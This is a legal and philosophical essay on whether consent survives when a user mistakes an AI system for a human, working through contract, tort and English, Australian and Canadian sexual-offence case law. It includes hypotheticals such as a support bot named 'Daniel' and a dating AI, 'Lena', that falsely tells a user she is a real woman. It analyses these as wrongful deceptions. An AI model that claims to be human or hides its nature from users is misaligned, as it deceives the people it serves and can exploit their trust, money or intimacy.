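# Deception and consent when an AI system is taken for a human

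## How deception can defeat consent

Consent makes an act allowable that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. A surgeon who operates without consent, for example, commits battery, the legal wrong of harmful or offensive contact. Deception can deprive consent of this effect, which lawyers call *vitiating* the consent. Judges have argued since the nineteenth century over which deceptions do this, mostly in cases about sex, and contract lawyers and medical ethicists debate similar questions in their own fields. AI systems raise these questions in a new setting, because many people now talk with software believing it is human, and some of them pay money, confide secrets or act sexually during the conversation. Some would have refused had they known. Whether their consent still counts depends on what they consented to and what they were wrong about.

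### Saying yes and consenting

Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, explains how consent works using the example of a borrowed mug. Because the mug has an owner, other people may not take it. If the owner lets someone borrow it, that person can take it without wronging the owner. An emergency might also justify taking the mug, if doing so saved a life with little harm, but that justification doesn't depend on the owner's choice.

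Sullivan and Simester (2023), in *Consent in Modern Criminal Law*, distinguish assent from consent. Assent is the act of agreeing, such as a nod, a signature or a spoken yes. Consent is the legal conclusion that the assent has effect. Someone who hands over a wallet at knifepoint assents but does not consent. In a dispute about a hidden AI system, nobody is likely to deny that the user typed the words or clicked the button, so the argument is nearly always about whether that assent counts as consent. They think the answer should depend on the kind of transaction, because the reasons for giving effect to a choice to buy something differ from the reasons for giving effect to a choice to have sex.

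Valid consent usually requires capacity, freedom and enough understanding, the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out for medicine. A patient with advanced dementia may lack capacity, and one whose doctor threatens to withdraw care lacks freedom. Deception mostly undermines consent by impairing understanding, though some philosophers explain the problem differently.

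Nobody knows everything about what they agree to. A volunteer in a drug trial, for example, agrees to take something whose effects the trial is meant to discover. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that consent requires little understanding: a person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. They illustrate the last requirement with a doctor who asks a patient, Vincent, to let her put a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures a thin syringe, but she means a much wider gun needle, which he would have refused. If Vincent took her to be asking about medical needles in general, he has consented to the gun needle, even though he didn't expect it. If he took her to mean a syringe, they never reached an agreement, and he has not given her permission to use any needle.

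On this account, people can validly consent while ignorant of facts that would have changed their minds. Millum and Bromwich avoid excusing deception by also considering the conduct of the person who asks for consent. They describe Miguel, a cancer patient who joins a vaccine trial. If the vaccine carries a risk that no scientist has discovered, his consent is valid. If his doctor knows of a risk, has reason to think he would care, and withholds it, his consent is invalid, even though he is equally ignorant in both cases. They think it is invalid because the doctor has taken control of his decision. Suppose instead that Miguel is terrified of beards and nobody mentions that the lead researcher has one. His consent is still valid, because nobody had reason to think the beard relevant. If this is right, the validity of users' consent depends largely on what the deployer of an AI system (the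 person or company that puts it to use with the public) had reason to believe about them.

Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, describe some of the same wrongs differently. They argue that when a man secretly removes a condom during sex, his partner's consent is valid, but it is consent to a different act from the one that took place. On either description, he acted without permission. Their account requires settling what someone agreed to before asking how bad the lie was.

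### Void, voidable, and valid but wrongly obtained

Void consent has no effect from the start. For example, a woman who signs a loan guarantee that she reasonably takes for a parcel receipt has not guaranteed the loan. Voidable consent is effective until the deceived person chooses to cancel it. If a man sells his bicycle for a forged check, the sale stands unless he cancels it after discovering the forgery.

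If the buyer sells the bicycle to an innocent student before the original sale is cancelled, the student may get to keep it. According to Sullivan and Simester, fraud normally makes a sale voidable rather than void because third parties need to be able to rely on who appears to own what. In exceptional cases, a mistake about who the other party is can make the contract void. None of this applies to sex or surgery, where no third party acquires anything and nobody can hand back what they took. A court dealing with a sexual act has to decide whether there was permission at the time.

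Consent can also be valid even when someone behaved badly in getting it. Millum and Bromwich describe a doctor who hides a risk that the patient has already learned about from another source. The doctor disrespects the patient and tries to control the decision, but the attempt fails, so the consent is valid.

### Lies about the act and lies about the reason

Lawyers have long classified frauds by what the lie is about. Fraud in the factum is a lie about what someone is doing or asking the victim to agree to, so the victim never agreed to that thing. In an example from LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, a business-law textbook chapter, Gaston reads and approves a contract, Alphonse swaps in a different one, and Gaston signs it, so there is no contract. Fraud in the inducement is a lie about a reason for agreeing, told to someone who knows what they are agreeing to. If Alphonse sells Gaston a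 car with the false assurance that a mechanic has just overhauled it, the contract is voidable.

The traditional consequences are harsher on the victim when the case involves bodily contact. *Fraudulently Induced Consent to Intentional Torts* (Fischer, 1977) gives two standard hypotheticals. In the first, a man who knows he has a venereal disease infects his partner without telling her. Her consent is invalid because she agreed only to harmless contact. In the second, a man pays for sex with a counterfeit bill. The woman's consent is supposed to stand because she knew exactly what she was permitting and was wrong only about the payment.

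Fischer thinks the distinction has no basis. It entered American tort law in 1934 with the First Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law. Its drafters supported the distinction with little more than the remark that no court had yet imposed liability for such a lie where it did no substantial harm. Fischer's best counterexample is a surgeon who wants a fee and tells a patient that only amputating his leg will save his life. The patient knows exactly what the surgeon will do. The lie concerns only his reason for agreeing, yet nobody would call his consent valid. Fischer concludes that fraud of either kind always invalidates consent.

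The amputation case shows that the rule needs an exception for serious physical harm, but it does not by itself show that every lie about a reason should count. The counterfeit bill is a harder case than Fischer allows. The more damaging objection is that lawyers can move the line at will. Fischer's American authorities treat hidden disease as fraud in the factum, while the English judges in *R v Clarence* (1888) refused to convict a husband who had concealed a disease from his wife. The claim "I am a person" could just as easily be placed on either side of the line, as a lie about who is asking or a lie about what the conversation is.

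### Lies that matter enough

A fact is material if it is likely to matter to a reasonable person's decision. If a seller says a house was built in 1922 when it was built in 1923, the error is ordinarily not material. LibreTexts, drawing on the American restatement of contract law, adds that the date becomes material if the seller knows that the buyer has a sentimental reason for wanting a house from 1922.

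The but-for test is met if the person would have refused had they known the truth. For example, a vegetarian who would have sent back the soup on learning that it contained chicken stock meets the test, whatever the other diners would have done.

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, defends a strong form of the but-for test for sex. He argues against the widely held view that lying about one's hair color, job or romantic intentions to get sex is only a minor wrong. On his account, if a man lies about his profession, and his real profession would have been a deal breaker, the lie invalidates his partner's consent and is a serious wrong. Bromwich and Millum, who disagree with him in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, point out that his test has two parts: the deception must concern the sexual encounter, and it must concern a deal breaker. Sullivan and Simester raise the practical worry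 that under such a test a false "I love you" could be grounds for a serious sexual offense. That is a good reason to keep the test out of a criminal statute, but a weaker reason to reject it as a moral test, since many serious wrongs are not crimes.

A buyer in a contract dispute has less to prove. According to LibreTexts, it is enough that the buyer believed the lie and treated it as an important factor, even if he would have agreed without it. But the lie must have influenced his decision, so someone who buys a car for its tail fins has no case if the dealer falsely called it "a recognized classic".

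### Permission for what?

Consent is given to particular acts. In Millum and Bromwich's example, a patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not thereby consented to a hug. Saying that a user "consented to the interaction" is therefore ambiguous, and much of the confusion about hidden AI systems starts with this ambiguity. Talking to someone seldom needs consent. A stranger who replies to a remark at a bus stop violates no one's rights. Similarly, if a chatbot only chats, there may be no consent for the deception to invalidate, even if the user has a fair complaint about being deceived.

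A conversation can nevertheless carry permissions that do need consent, and four of them come up repeatedly with AI systems.

One kind of consent is permission for sexual activity. Software in a chat window cannot touch anybody, so the user usually permits it to watch, to receive intimate images, or to direct what the user does. Sullivan and Simester note that nobody needs law to know whose arm is whose, so the commercial need for certainty, which is why a defrauded seller's consent still counts, does not apply here.

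The standard for consent is less strict when a company takes money, because buyers are by default expected to look out for themselves and the company can repay money it should not have taken.

Another kind of consent is permission to record a person or use their information. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023) argue in *Online consent* that people's consent to online privacy policies is largely morally unproblematic. They borrow the idea of a right not to know from medical ethics, where a patient may decline to hear the details of a treatment. The analogy has some force when the information is available on request, but it fits badly when the user has a false belief about who is listening, because people cannot decline information they don't know is missing.

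Consent to be a research subject has the most demanding standards. Bromwich and Millum (2013) open their discussion of disclosure with a 1963 case in which researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. Research subjects may now withdraw at any point. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists routinely run studies that depend on deceiving participants, and American federal rules waive the information requirement for some minimal-risk research.

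### Silence, a human manner, and a false claim

An undisclosed AI is an AI system whose user has not been told that it is one. The deployer may simply have kept silent. American courts do not usually treat silence as fraud; Fischer says it is fraud only where special circumstances call for disclosure. LibreTexts describes a 1991 case in which a New York court found such circumstances. The seller of an old house had publicized its reputed poltergeists on village tours and in *Reader's Digest*, but had not mentioned them to the buyer. The court let the buyer cancel because no reasonable inspection would have revealed the house's reputation. A chatbot's user may also be unable to detect the truth by inspection, but can at least ask whether it is an AI.

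An AI system with a human name and manner does more to deceive than one that simply doesn't disclose that it is an AI. For example, the chat window might show the name "Daniel", perhaps with a photograph and a pause for typing, and Daniel might mention that it has been a busy morning. LibreTexts defines concealment as an act equivalent to a statement that the facts are otherwise, and the textbook case is a seller who paints over a building's defects. A first name alone is weak concealment, since people also name ships and hurricanes, but the remark about the busy morning is itself a small falsehood.

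A false claim of humanity is a statement, by an AI system or by those who run it, that the system is a human being. The clearest case is a false answer to a sincere question, though the deployer may not have intended that answer. According to LibreTexts, the victim of an intentional misrepresentation can cancel a contract however minor the point, while a careless or innocent misrepresentation allows cancellation only if it is material. A customer who relied on a chatbot's claim to be human therefore need not prove that the claim was material if the deployer instructed the chatbot to pass as human, but must prove it if the deployer did not expect the claim.

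These distinctions come largely from commerce. Sullivan and Simester doubt that the difference between lying and staying silent should matter much in sexual cases. They would give each party in such cases a duty to correct misunderstandings about anything central to the encounter.

### A support chat

Suppose a woman whose router has died opens a support chat with her internet company. The agent is an AI system, but she takes it for a human. She says good morning, apologizes for the bother and thanks the agent twice. She types in her card number to pay $60 for a replacement, and clicks yes to a notice that the company will record the chat "for training".

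Her politeness involves no permission, since nobody needed her consent to receive a thank-you, though she may later feel foolish about having been kind to software. She does give two permissions however the company behaves, but its conduct affects the beliefs behind them.

| The company's conduct | Permission to charge the card | Permission to record the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: the window says only "Support" | She permits a $60 charge for a router. Nobody has told her anything false. | She lets the company keep her words. Nobody has told her who or what is reading them. |
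| Human name and manner: the agent is "Daniel", who is having a busy morning | She permits the same charge, perhaps in the belief that an employee is handling her card number. | She permits the same recording, perhaps in the belief that it captures an employee's work as well as her own words. |
| False claim of humanity: she asks whether Daniel is a real person, and the reply is yes | She permits the same charge, after a false answer to a direct question. | She permits the same recording, after the same false answer. |

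A customer who believes Daniel is human will probably take "training" to mean that supervisors use old chats to teach new staff, while the company may mean that it will use her words to train an AI model. As with Vincent's needle, this difference raises a question about her consent to the recording. It doesn't affect her consent to the charge, because $60 for a router means the same thing to both sides.

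This case does not involve sexual permission, but it might involve permission for research, if the company has assigned half its customers to "Daniel" and half to a plain label to publish a study of which group spends more. The study would then need its own permission under all three kinds of conduct, and the company did not ask her for it in the notice about recording.

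## R v Clarence: which lies undo consent

In *R v Clarence* (1888), most of the judges held that a lie undoes consent to sex only if it concerns the nature of the act or the identity of the person doing it. The judges rejected "fraud vitiates consent" as a general rule, although lawyers often cite the case for that maxim. Later courts have discarded much of the judges' reasoning but kept a version of the limit, so anyone who argues that a hidden AI system invalidates a user's sexual consent has to address it.

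### A husband's silence

Clarence knew he had gonorrhea when he had sex with his wife, who did not know. He did not intend to infect her, but she caught the disease. According to the Court of Appeal in *R v Dica* (2004), the judges in *Clarence* assumed that she would have refused had she known. If the but-for test had been the law, Clarence would therefore have lost.

Prosecutors charged Clarence with inflicting grievous bodily harm (section 20) and assault causing actual bodily harm (section 47) under the Offences Against the Person Act 1861. A jury convicted him of both. Thirteen judges heard his appeal and quashed the convictions by nine votes to four.

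Consent mattered because the majority thought both offenses required an assault, and sex with a consenting partner is not an assault. The wife's consent was also partly a legal fiction. The law of the time treated a woman as having given her husband a permanent right to sex by marrying him, and Baron Pollock wrote that she had "no right or power to refuse her consent". This fiction appears throughout the majority's reasoning, so the case is a poor guide to what a real agreement covers.

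Mr Justice Wills attacked the maxim. He wrote that if a woman was paid for sex in bad money, it would be "childish to say that she did not consent". He also imagined a heartless criminal who seduces someone by posing as a devoted lover from a good family. If every such lie undid consent, this man would be a rapist, and so would most bigamists. Wills could not see where the law would stop once it went beyond impersonated husbands and sham medical treatment. He added that the infection could not be what made Clarence's act an assault. If it was an assault because his wife would have refused had she known he was infected, it would have been one even if she had stayed healthy.

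Later courts repeated Stephen J's rule that only fraud about the nature of the act or the identity of the person turns agreed sex into rape. He preferred to say that in such cases there is no consent, because "the act consented to is not the act done". Such consent is void, and Stephen recognized no voidable kind. Clarence's wife knew what the act was and who was doing it, so he considered her consent "as full and conscious as consent could be". He also thought section 20 covered direct injuries such as cuts and blows, and that infection was too slow and uncertain to count.

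These are good reasons for not calling every seducer a rapist, but they are weaker as an account of consent. Wills concluded that the woman consented because it would be odd to call the man with bad money a rapist. He could equally have concluded that her consent was defective and that the man had committed some other crime. Parliament had created such a crime three years earlier by making it an offense to procure sex by false pretenses.

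Field, Hawkins, Day and Charles JJ dissented. Hawkins reasoned that because section 47 mentions assault and section 20 does not, a person could inflict grievous harm without assaulting anyone. The House of Lords adopted his reading almost a century later. Hawkins accepted that a husband had a right to sex but denied that it entitled him to endanger his wife's health. One dissenter, quoted in Bibbings's chapter on the case, refused to join in telling the world that a husband could go unpunished for "such atrocious barbarity".

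Field's dissent bears more directly on consent. He agreed with Stephen that consent to one act is not consent to an act of a different nature, but he thought the wife had agreed to sex without agreeing to it in its actual conditions. The two judges reached opposite results from nearly the same principle because they described the act differently. She consented if the act was sex with her husband, but not if it was sex with a man who had gonorrhea, and the principle does not determine which description a judge should use.

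### Impersonators and sham doctors

Judges had taken decades to settle even the two exceptions that Stephen allowed. The High Court of Australia's *Papadimitropoulos v The Queen* (1957) traces them back to 1822, when a man named Jackson entered a house at night, planning to have sex with the householder's wife by pretending to be her husband. She discovered the trick and he ran. A jury convicted him of burglary with intent to commit rape. Twelve judges then considered whether the plan would have been rape if it had worked, and eight said it would not. Chief Justice Dallas contrasted compelling a woman against her will with "beguiling her into consent and co-operation". English courts followed the eight for more than forty years, up to *R v Barrow* in 1868.

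Courts convicted earlier in cases of sham treatment. In *R v Case* (1850), judges upheld the assault conviction of a medical man who had told a young patient that sex was a treatment for her illness. In *R v Flattery* (1877), a quack told a similar story, and the court upheld his conviction for rape. Field J, who later dissented in *Clarence*, reasoned that only consent to sex would have been a defence, and the patient had not given it.

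Irish judges extended this reasoning to impersonation in *R v Dee* (1884). A woman had mistaken a stranger for her husband, and the judges held that she had agreed only to sex with her husband. Parliament adopted the Irish judges' view in 1885, declaring that a man who got a married woman to have sex with him by impersonating her husband was guilty of rape.

When Stephen wrote his rule, impersonation had clearly undone consent in English law for only three years. He had also been uneasy about the medical exception, complaining in an 1883 textbook that *Flattery* almost overruled the principle that sex obtained by fraud is not rape. It is therefore hard to believe that his two categories simply follow from what consent is. Judges and legislators assembled them case by case, and they were right to do so, since few people would now defend the view that a woman consents to sex with a man who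 impersonates her husband.

### A false marriage and an unpaid £25

In June 1956 Dena Karnezi, a Greek woman in Melbourne who spoke no English, went to a registry office with John Papadimitropoulos, where they signed a notice that they intended to marry. She testified that he then told her they were married. They told their employers the same thing, rented a room and had sex over the next few days. Then he left one morning and did not come back.

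A jury convicted him of rape, and two of the three judges in the state's appeal court agreed, reasoning that she had consented to a marital act and received "an act wholly different in moral character". The High Court of Australia quashed the conviction. It held that rape concerns consent to physical penetration. To consent, the woman must perceive what is about to happen, who the man is and the character of what he is doing, but "once the consent is comprehending and actual the inducing causes cannot destroy its reality". The High Court judges called the man's conduct wicked and heartless. They also observed that men had been staging mock marriages for centuries, with no reported case of one being prosecuted as rape.

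The High Court also said, in a point lawyers tend to overlook, that the victim's mistake makes her consent unreal, and that the fraud that caused the mistake matters less. Fraud gets the attention because it shows that the man knew she was mistaken. If this is right, a person who wrongly believes she is dealing with a human is in the same position whether someone lied to her or merely let her go on believing it. The difference between a lie and silence affects how guilty the other party is.

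A case like Wills's hypothetical about bad money also came to court eventually. In *R v Linekar* (1994), a seventeen-year-old had agreed to pay a woman £25 for sex and left without paying. She said he had forced her, but the jury told the judge it had convicted him because he had never intended to pay and this fraud had vitiated her consent. The judge sentenced him to probation and community service, an unusually light sentence for rape. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to The Independent's law notes, it held that only frauds about the nature of the act or the identity of the person could vitiate consent in a rape case.

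The court relied on a 1983 report by the Criminal Law Revision Committee, a body of senior lawyers that advised on reform. The committee gave the example of a man who promises a woman a fur coat in return for sex and never means to buy it. It thought that Parliament should specify which lies make sex rape, because leaving that decision to each jury would make the crime unpredictable. In its view, rape should cover lies about the nature of the act and the impersonation of a husband or any other man, while every other fraud should fall under the lesser offense of procuring sex by false pretenses.

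That lesser offense made the narrow rule easier to accept, because a liar who was not guilty of rape could still go to prison. Parliament repealed the offense in 2003. The nearest modern offense, causing someone to engage in sexual activity, applies only where the victim did not consent. When an English court finds that a lie did not undo consent, there is now often no other sexual offense that applies.

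### Consent to sex and consent to infection

Mohammed Dica learned in 1995 that he had HIV. He later had unprotected sex with two women, who both contracted the virus. Prosecutors charged him under section 20, the section Clarence had been charged under, rather than with rape. A jury convicted him after the trial judge ruled that *Clarence* no longer offered any guidance and that the women's consent, if they gave it, was irrelevant.

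The Court of Appeal agreed with him about *Clarence*. The House of Lords had already decided that someone can inflict grievous harm without an assault or physical violence, and had abandoned the fiction that a wife always consents. The judges said that Clarence's conviction under section 20 would stand if his case were heard today.

The appeal judges disagreed with the trial judge about consent, because they thought he had treated two separate questions as one. The women had agreed to have sex, but if Dica had concealed his illness, they had not agreed to risk infection. Someone who knows of the risk and accepts it does consent to it, though, and Dica claimed that he had told both women he was infected. No jury had considered that claim, so the court ordered a retrial.

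*Dica* therefore removed *Clarence* as a defense to infecting someone but left the earlier case's rule about sex largely unchanged. The judges said explicitly that Dica was not guilty of rape, because the women had consented to intercourse. In *R v B* (2006), the same court confirmed that a man's hiding his HIV does not in itself invalidate his partner's consent to sex.

The same distinction applies to hidden AI systems. A user who sends an intimate photograph to an AI system she believes is a man may have agreed to let him look at it, but not to let a company train an image model on it. If so, a company that trains on the photograph exceeds her permission, even if the rest of her consent remains valid despite the man not existing.

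### "Agrees by choice"

Section 74 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 now defines consent for English sexual offenses. It requires that a person "agrees by choice" and is free and able to choose. Section 76 covers only two kinds of deception, and courts have read it narrowly. A court must conclusively presume that there was no consent if the defendant intentionally deceived the victim about the nature or purpose of the act, or intentionally obtained consent by impersonating someone the victim knows personally. The defendant cannot rebut this presumption by showing that the victim would have agreed anyway.

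The section 76 presumptions resemble Stephen's two frauds but also cover deception about "purpose", which let judges in *R v Devonald* (2008) apply them to a man who posed online as an invented person. A lie outside section 76 can still defeat consent under section 74. When Sweden sought Julian Assange's extradition in 2011, English judges held that a jury could find no consent where a woman had insisted on a condom and the man had knowingly not used one. In *R (F) v DPP* (2013), they took the same view of a man who penetrated his partner after deciding to break his promise to withdraw. Other decisions under section 74 are harder to reconcile. In *R v McNally* (2013), deception about gender could negate consent, while in *Monica* (2018) an undercover policeman's false identity did not.

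In *R v Lawrance* (2020), the Court of Appeal limited which lies undo consent. Jason Lawrance met a woman through a dating website and told her that he had had a vasectomy. She asked him again in her bedroom, saying she did not want to risk pregnancy, and he repeated the lie. The next morning he messaged her to admit that he was fertile. She became pregnant and had an abortion. A jury convicted him of raping her, but the Court of Appeal quashed those convictions.

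The judges accepted that Lawrance's victim had relied on the lie and would otherwise have refused unprotected sex, but they held that this but-for test is "insufficient of itself" to undo consent. People also lie about being single and about their religion, politics, jobs and money, and these lies can be central to someone's decision without making the sex rape. The lie must be closely connected to the nature or purpose of intercourse, or to its performance, rather than to the broad circumstances around it. Unlike the women in the condom and withdrawal cases, who had placed limits on what could physically happen, Lawrance's victim had agreed to everything that physically happened, and the lie concerned only its risks and consequences. The judges added that it made no difference whether a defendant lied or failed to disclose the truth.

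The trial judge had called this distinction between the act and its consequences "artificial", with some justification, since a woman who asks for a condom and a woman who asks about a vasectomy may both want to avoid pregnancy. Academic critics object more fundamentally that *Lawrance* abandons free choice, the idea on which Parliament built section 74. If consent means agreeing by choice, they argue, the person choosing decides which facts matter, and judges should not rule some of them out in advance. They read the earlier cases under the Act as consistent with this principle. The wording of the test gives them some support. "Nature or purpose" comes from section 76, where it triggers an automatic presumption, and the court used it to restrict section 74, where the words do not appear.

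In reply, the Court of Appeal pointed out that Parliament knew the old rule when it legislated in 2003, that official bodies had warned it how hard the problem was, and that it showed no sign of wanting a radical change. Rape carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so there is also a case for leaving any extension to Parliament. But these points support the result better than the reasoning. The judges said that the lie had not taken away the woman's freedom to choose "whether to have the sexual intercourse which occurred". That is true only if we can describe what occurred without mentioning that the man was fertile, which was the one thing she had asked about.

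Five years later, in *R v BVA* (2025), the Court of Appeal applied the test more generously. A man had filmed his partner on his phone while touching her sexually as she slept. At trial she accepted that she might have agreed to the touching but said she would never have agreed to the filming. The jury convicted him of sexual assault, and the court upheld the conviction in October 2025. He had held the phone close to her body, the filming had started and stopped with the touching, and making the video was a central purpose of what he did. The trial judge had said that the filming turned something private and passing into something permanent that could become public.

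The Court of Appeal kept the rule that but-for causation is not enough, and again treated silence like a lie. It also said that a deception can undo consent even if it does not concern the physical performance of the act. The judges conceded that the authorities are hard to reconcile, and they confined their decision to its facts because filming might be only background in another case. Even so, filming can now count as part of a sexual act, while a man's fertility does not. The limit in *Lawrance* therefore looks more like a case-by-case judgment about what the encounter was than a principle about bodies.

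### Canada: dishonesty and serious harm

Canadian courts once used a list much like Stephen's. The old Criminal Code covered consent obtained by false representations about the "nature and quality of the act". McCann wrote in the *Ottawa Law Review* that, under this wording, a choirmaster who disguises the nature of intercourse is guilty of rape, but a bigamist who lies about being single is not. McCann thought the phrase left the law open to "unlimited semantics".

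Parliament later replaced the phrase with the word "fraud", and in *R v Cuerrier* (1998) the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide what that word covered. Henry Cuerrier had unprotected sex with two women, neither of whom caught HIV, without telling them he had the virus. The majority held that fraud undoes consent if the accused was dishonest, which can include failing to disclose something, and the dishonesty exposed the victim to a significant risk of serious bodily harm. In *R v Mabior* (2012) the court explained that for HIV this means a realistic possibility of transmission, which is absent if the person has a low viral load and uses a condom.

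In *R v Hutchinson* (2014), a man secretly poked holes in his condoms and his partner became pregnant. All seven judges upheld his conviction, but for different reasons. Four found that she had agreed to the sexual activity, which they defined as the physical act, its sexual nature and the identity of her partner. They held that fraud had invalidated her agreement, because he had been dishonest and an unwanted pregnancy was as serious a harm as the one in *Cuerrier*. They warned that financial loss, or distress at having been deceived, would not be enough. The other three thought she had never agreed to sex with a sabotaged condom. In *R v Kirkpatrick* (2022), a five-to-four majority moved partway toward that view, holding that when someone insists on a condom, sex without one is a different activity.

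This approach would probably have produced a different result for Jason Lawrance, who lied and exposed his partner to pregnancy. It also lets judges weigh an injury instead of arguing over whether a fact belongs to the act or its surroundings. But it offers little to someone whose only complaint is about who was there. A man who undresses on camera for software he takes for a woman runs no risk of infection or pregnancy. His humiliation may be severe, but on the majority's account in *Hutchinson* distress at the lie does not count, so he would have to argue that he was mistaken about his partner's identity.

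### Whether being human is part of identity

Suppose a man meets "Lena", an AI system, on a dating site. He asks whether she is a real woman, and she says yes. He undresses for her, which he would never have done had he known the truth. The company running Lena knows what its users believe. The lie meets the but-for test, but *Lawrance* requires something more. The man could argue that having a human partner was part of the nature of the act, or that being human was part of his partner's identity. The company would argue that it was a background fact, like a lover's job.

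The man would struggle to argue that he was deceived about the nature of the act, because he knew that he was undressing, that it was sexual, and that something at the other end was responding. If he said that doing this for software is an altogether different kind of act, he would be arguing as the state judges did about the sham wedding, and the High Court of Australia rejected that argument. The sham-doctor cases might help him more. A patient who agrees to treatment and gets sex has mistaken one activity for another, and the man could say that he agreed to a sexual encounter between two people and was in fact alone. He could also cite *McNally*, in which the judges accepted that physically identical acts could differ in their sexual nature because of the partner's gender. It would be strange if a partner's gender could change the nature of the act but the absence of any human partner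 could not.

Section 76 will not help him on identity, because Lena does not impersonate anyone he knows. It would cover a company that cloned his wife's voice to get him to undress, which would be a modern version of the 1822 burglar's plan. Because Lena is an invented person, he has to argue under section 74 that being human is part of who someone is, and English courts have not been consistent about when an attribute counts as part of identity.

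In *R v Richardson*, a case from the late 1990s, a dentist kept treating patients after her professional regulator suspended her. Prosecutors argued that the patients had consented only to treatment by a dentist who was allowed to practice. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions for assault because the patients knew who she was, and the judges refused to extend "identity" to cover her qualifications.

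*R v Melin* (2019) supports the opposite view. Ozan Melin falsely presented himself as medically qualified and gave Botox injections to two women, who suffered serious harm. The Court of Appeal accepted that a qualification could form part of a person's identity where it was integral to who the patient thought was treating her. The judges in *R v Tabassum* (2000) had reached a similar result without using the word "identity". Women had let a man examine their breasts because they thought he was medically qualified, and Rose LJ said "there was no true consent", in a passage that the Court of Appeal later quoted in *Dica*.

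One way to reconcile these cases is to ask what role the other party was filling. Richardson was a trained dentist whose permission to practice had lapsed, while Melin was never the kind of practitioner his patients had gone to see. Applied to AI, this test makes being human part of the other party's identity in some dealings and incidental in others. A customer with a dead router wants a new one, and either a person or an AI can send it. The man undressing for Lena wants another person to see him, so an AI can't fill that role.

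But the same reasoning could remove the limit in *Lawrance*. A devout woman may want a husband of her own faith just as badly, and the judges listed lies about religion among those that leave consent intact. To keep that limit, we need some other difference between lies about being human and lies about religion. The best candidate is that a woman deceived about her lover's faith is wrong about a man she has met, while in Lena's case there was no woman for the man to be wrong about. He is closer to the wife in *R v Dee*, who agreed to sex with her husband, who was not there. The comparison is imperfect because her husband existed and Lena never did, but it is hard to see why the law should treat inventing a person more leniently than imitating one.

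The company might argue that Lena did exist, as a character with a consistent manner and a memory of her earlier conversations with the man, and that this character was what he came to know and like. This is the *Richardson* argument that he knew whom he was dealing with. It would have some force if he had wanted only good conversation, but it is a weak answer to someone who asked directly whether a real woman was watching.

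For sexual exchanges, then, identity is the most convincing of the three classifications, and an English court could adopt it under section 74 without overruling any precedent. But none of these cases involved an AI system, and a court could instead cite *Lawrance* and *Monica* to treat Lena's humanity as a broad circumstance.

Judges may hesitate to count being human as part of identity, because the law treats silence the same as a lie. A company that said nothing while its users assumed they were talking to people would also have failed to obtain their consent. Its best defense would be that it reasonably believed they knew they were talking to an AI, which is plausible for an app that advertises AI companions but much less so for a dating site. Prosecutors may have an easier case under *BVA*. If the man thought Lena was watching him live and the company was secretly keeping the video,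 they could argue that the recording itself undid his consent, without having to prove what Lena was.

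## R v Devonald: sexual acts for an invented person online

In *R v Devonald* (2008), the Court of Appeal considered a sexual act performed online for a woman who did not exist. The defendant was a 37-year-old man whose teenage daughter had broken up with a 16-year-old boy. He thought the boy had treated her badly, so he posed online as "Cassey", a 20-year-old woman, and befriended him. Cassey's messages soon turned to sex, and the boy performed a sexual act in front of his webcam. Devonald later said he had wanted to embarrass the boy and teach him a lesson. The case is the closest English precedent for a sexual exchange with an AI persona, because the boy would have had the same experience if a chatbot had written Cassey's messages.

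Prosecutors charged Devonald under section 4 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 with causing a person to engage in sexual activity without consent. They had to prove that he intentionally caused the activity, that it was sexual, that the boy did not consent, and that Devonald did not reasonably believe the boy consented. The offense requires no touching, so someone can commit it over the internet. The boy had reached sixteen, the English age of consent, so the case depended on whether Devonald's lie meant that the boy did not consent.

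### Knowing that the act was sexual

Prosecutors relied on the conclusive presumption in section 76 for deceptions about the "nature or purpose" of an act. Devonald's barrister argued that the presumption did not apply, because the boy knew he was doing something sexual and Cassey's identity was only a surrounding circumstance. She relied on *R v Jheeta* (2007), in which a man sent a woman text messages, supposedly from a police officer, telling her to have sex with him. The judges there held that he had deceived her about her situation but not about the nature or purpose of sex. They added that "common or garden lies" rarely concern either.

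The appeal judges accepted that the boy had understood the nature of the act, but the statute also covers deception about an act's purpose. They took an example from *R v Green* (2002), in which a doctor wired young men to monitors while they performed sexual acts on themselves, supposedly to test them for impotence. The men knew what they were physically doing but were mistaken about its purpose.

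The judges then had to explain why *Linekar*, the case of the unpaid £25, was different. The woman in that case agreed to sex with the man in front of her, and that was what took place. The money was a "secondary motive". The Court of Appeal held that the boy in *Devonald* agreed because he thought he was performing for the sexual gratification of a young woman with whom he had an online relationship. He was actually performing for his former girlfriend's father, who meant to humiliate him. The judges said that purpose "encompasses rather more" than whether the defendant wanted sexual gratification.

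No jury tested this reasoning. The trial judge ruled only that a jury could find a deception about purpose. Devonald then pleaded guilty, and the appeal judges refused him permission to appeal.

The decision also left it unclear whose purpose counts. Clough (2018), in *Conditional Consent and Purposeful Deception*, quotes the legal scholar Hyman Gross, who defines an activity's purpose as whatever the person engaging in it intends to accomplish. Here that person was the boy, and he was not mistaken about his own intention, which was to please Cassey. The decision therefore makes sense only if "purpose" includes Devonald's purpose in getting him to perform the act. Clough thinks the term is still vague after *Devonald*, and asks whether it would cover a woman who falsely says she is on the pill because she wants a child.

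### R v B: the wrong man watching

Five years later the Court of Appeal decided *R v B* (2013), also reported as *R v Bingham*. A man had posed online as two other men and induced his own girlfriend to perform sexual acts over a web link. The trial judge let the jury apply section 76. *R v B (2013)*, a case note from the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, says this was a mistake. The appeal judges said that courts must read the conclusive presumptions strictly. At the trial, nobody had analyzed the word "purpose" or told the jury that a deception about identity was not enough. The girlfriend was deceived about who was watching, but she correctly believed that she was performing for his sexual gratification.

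The two decisions are consistent if the test is the watcher's motive, since Devonald wanted to humiliate his victim and the man in *R v B* wanted sexual gratification. But section 76 would then cover someone who poses as a young woman out of spite and not someone who does it for sexual pleasure, which is strange because their victims might have exactly the same complaint.

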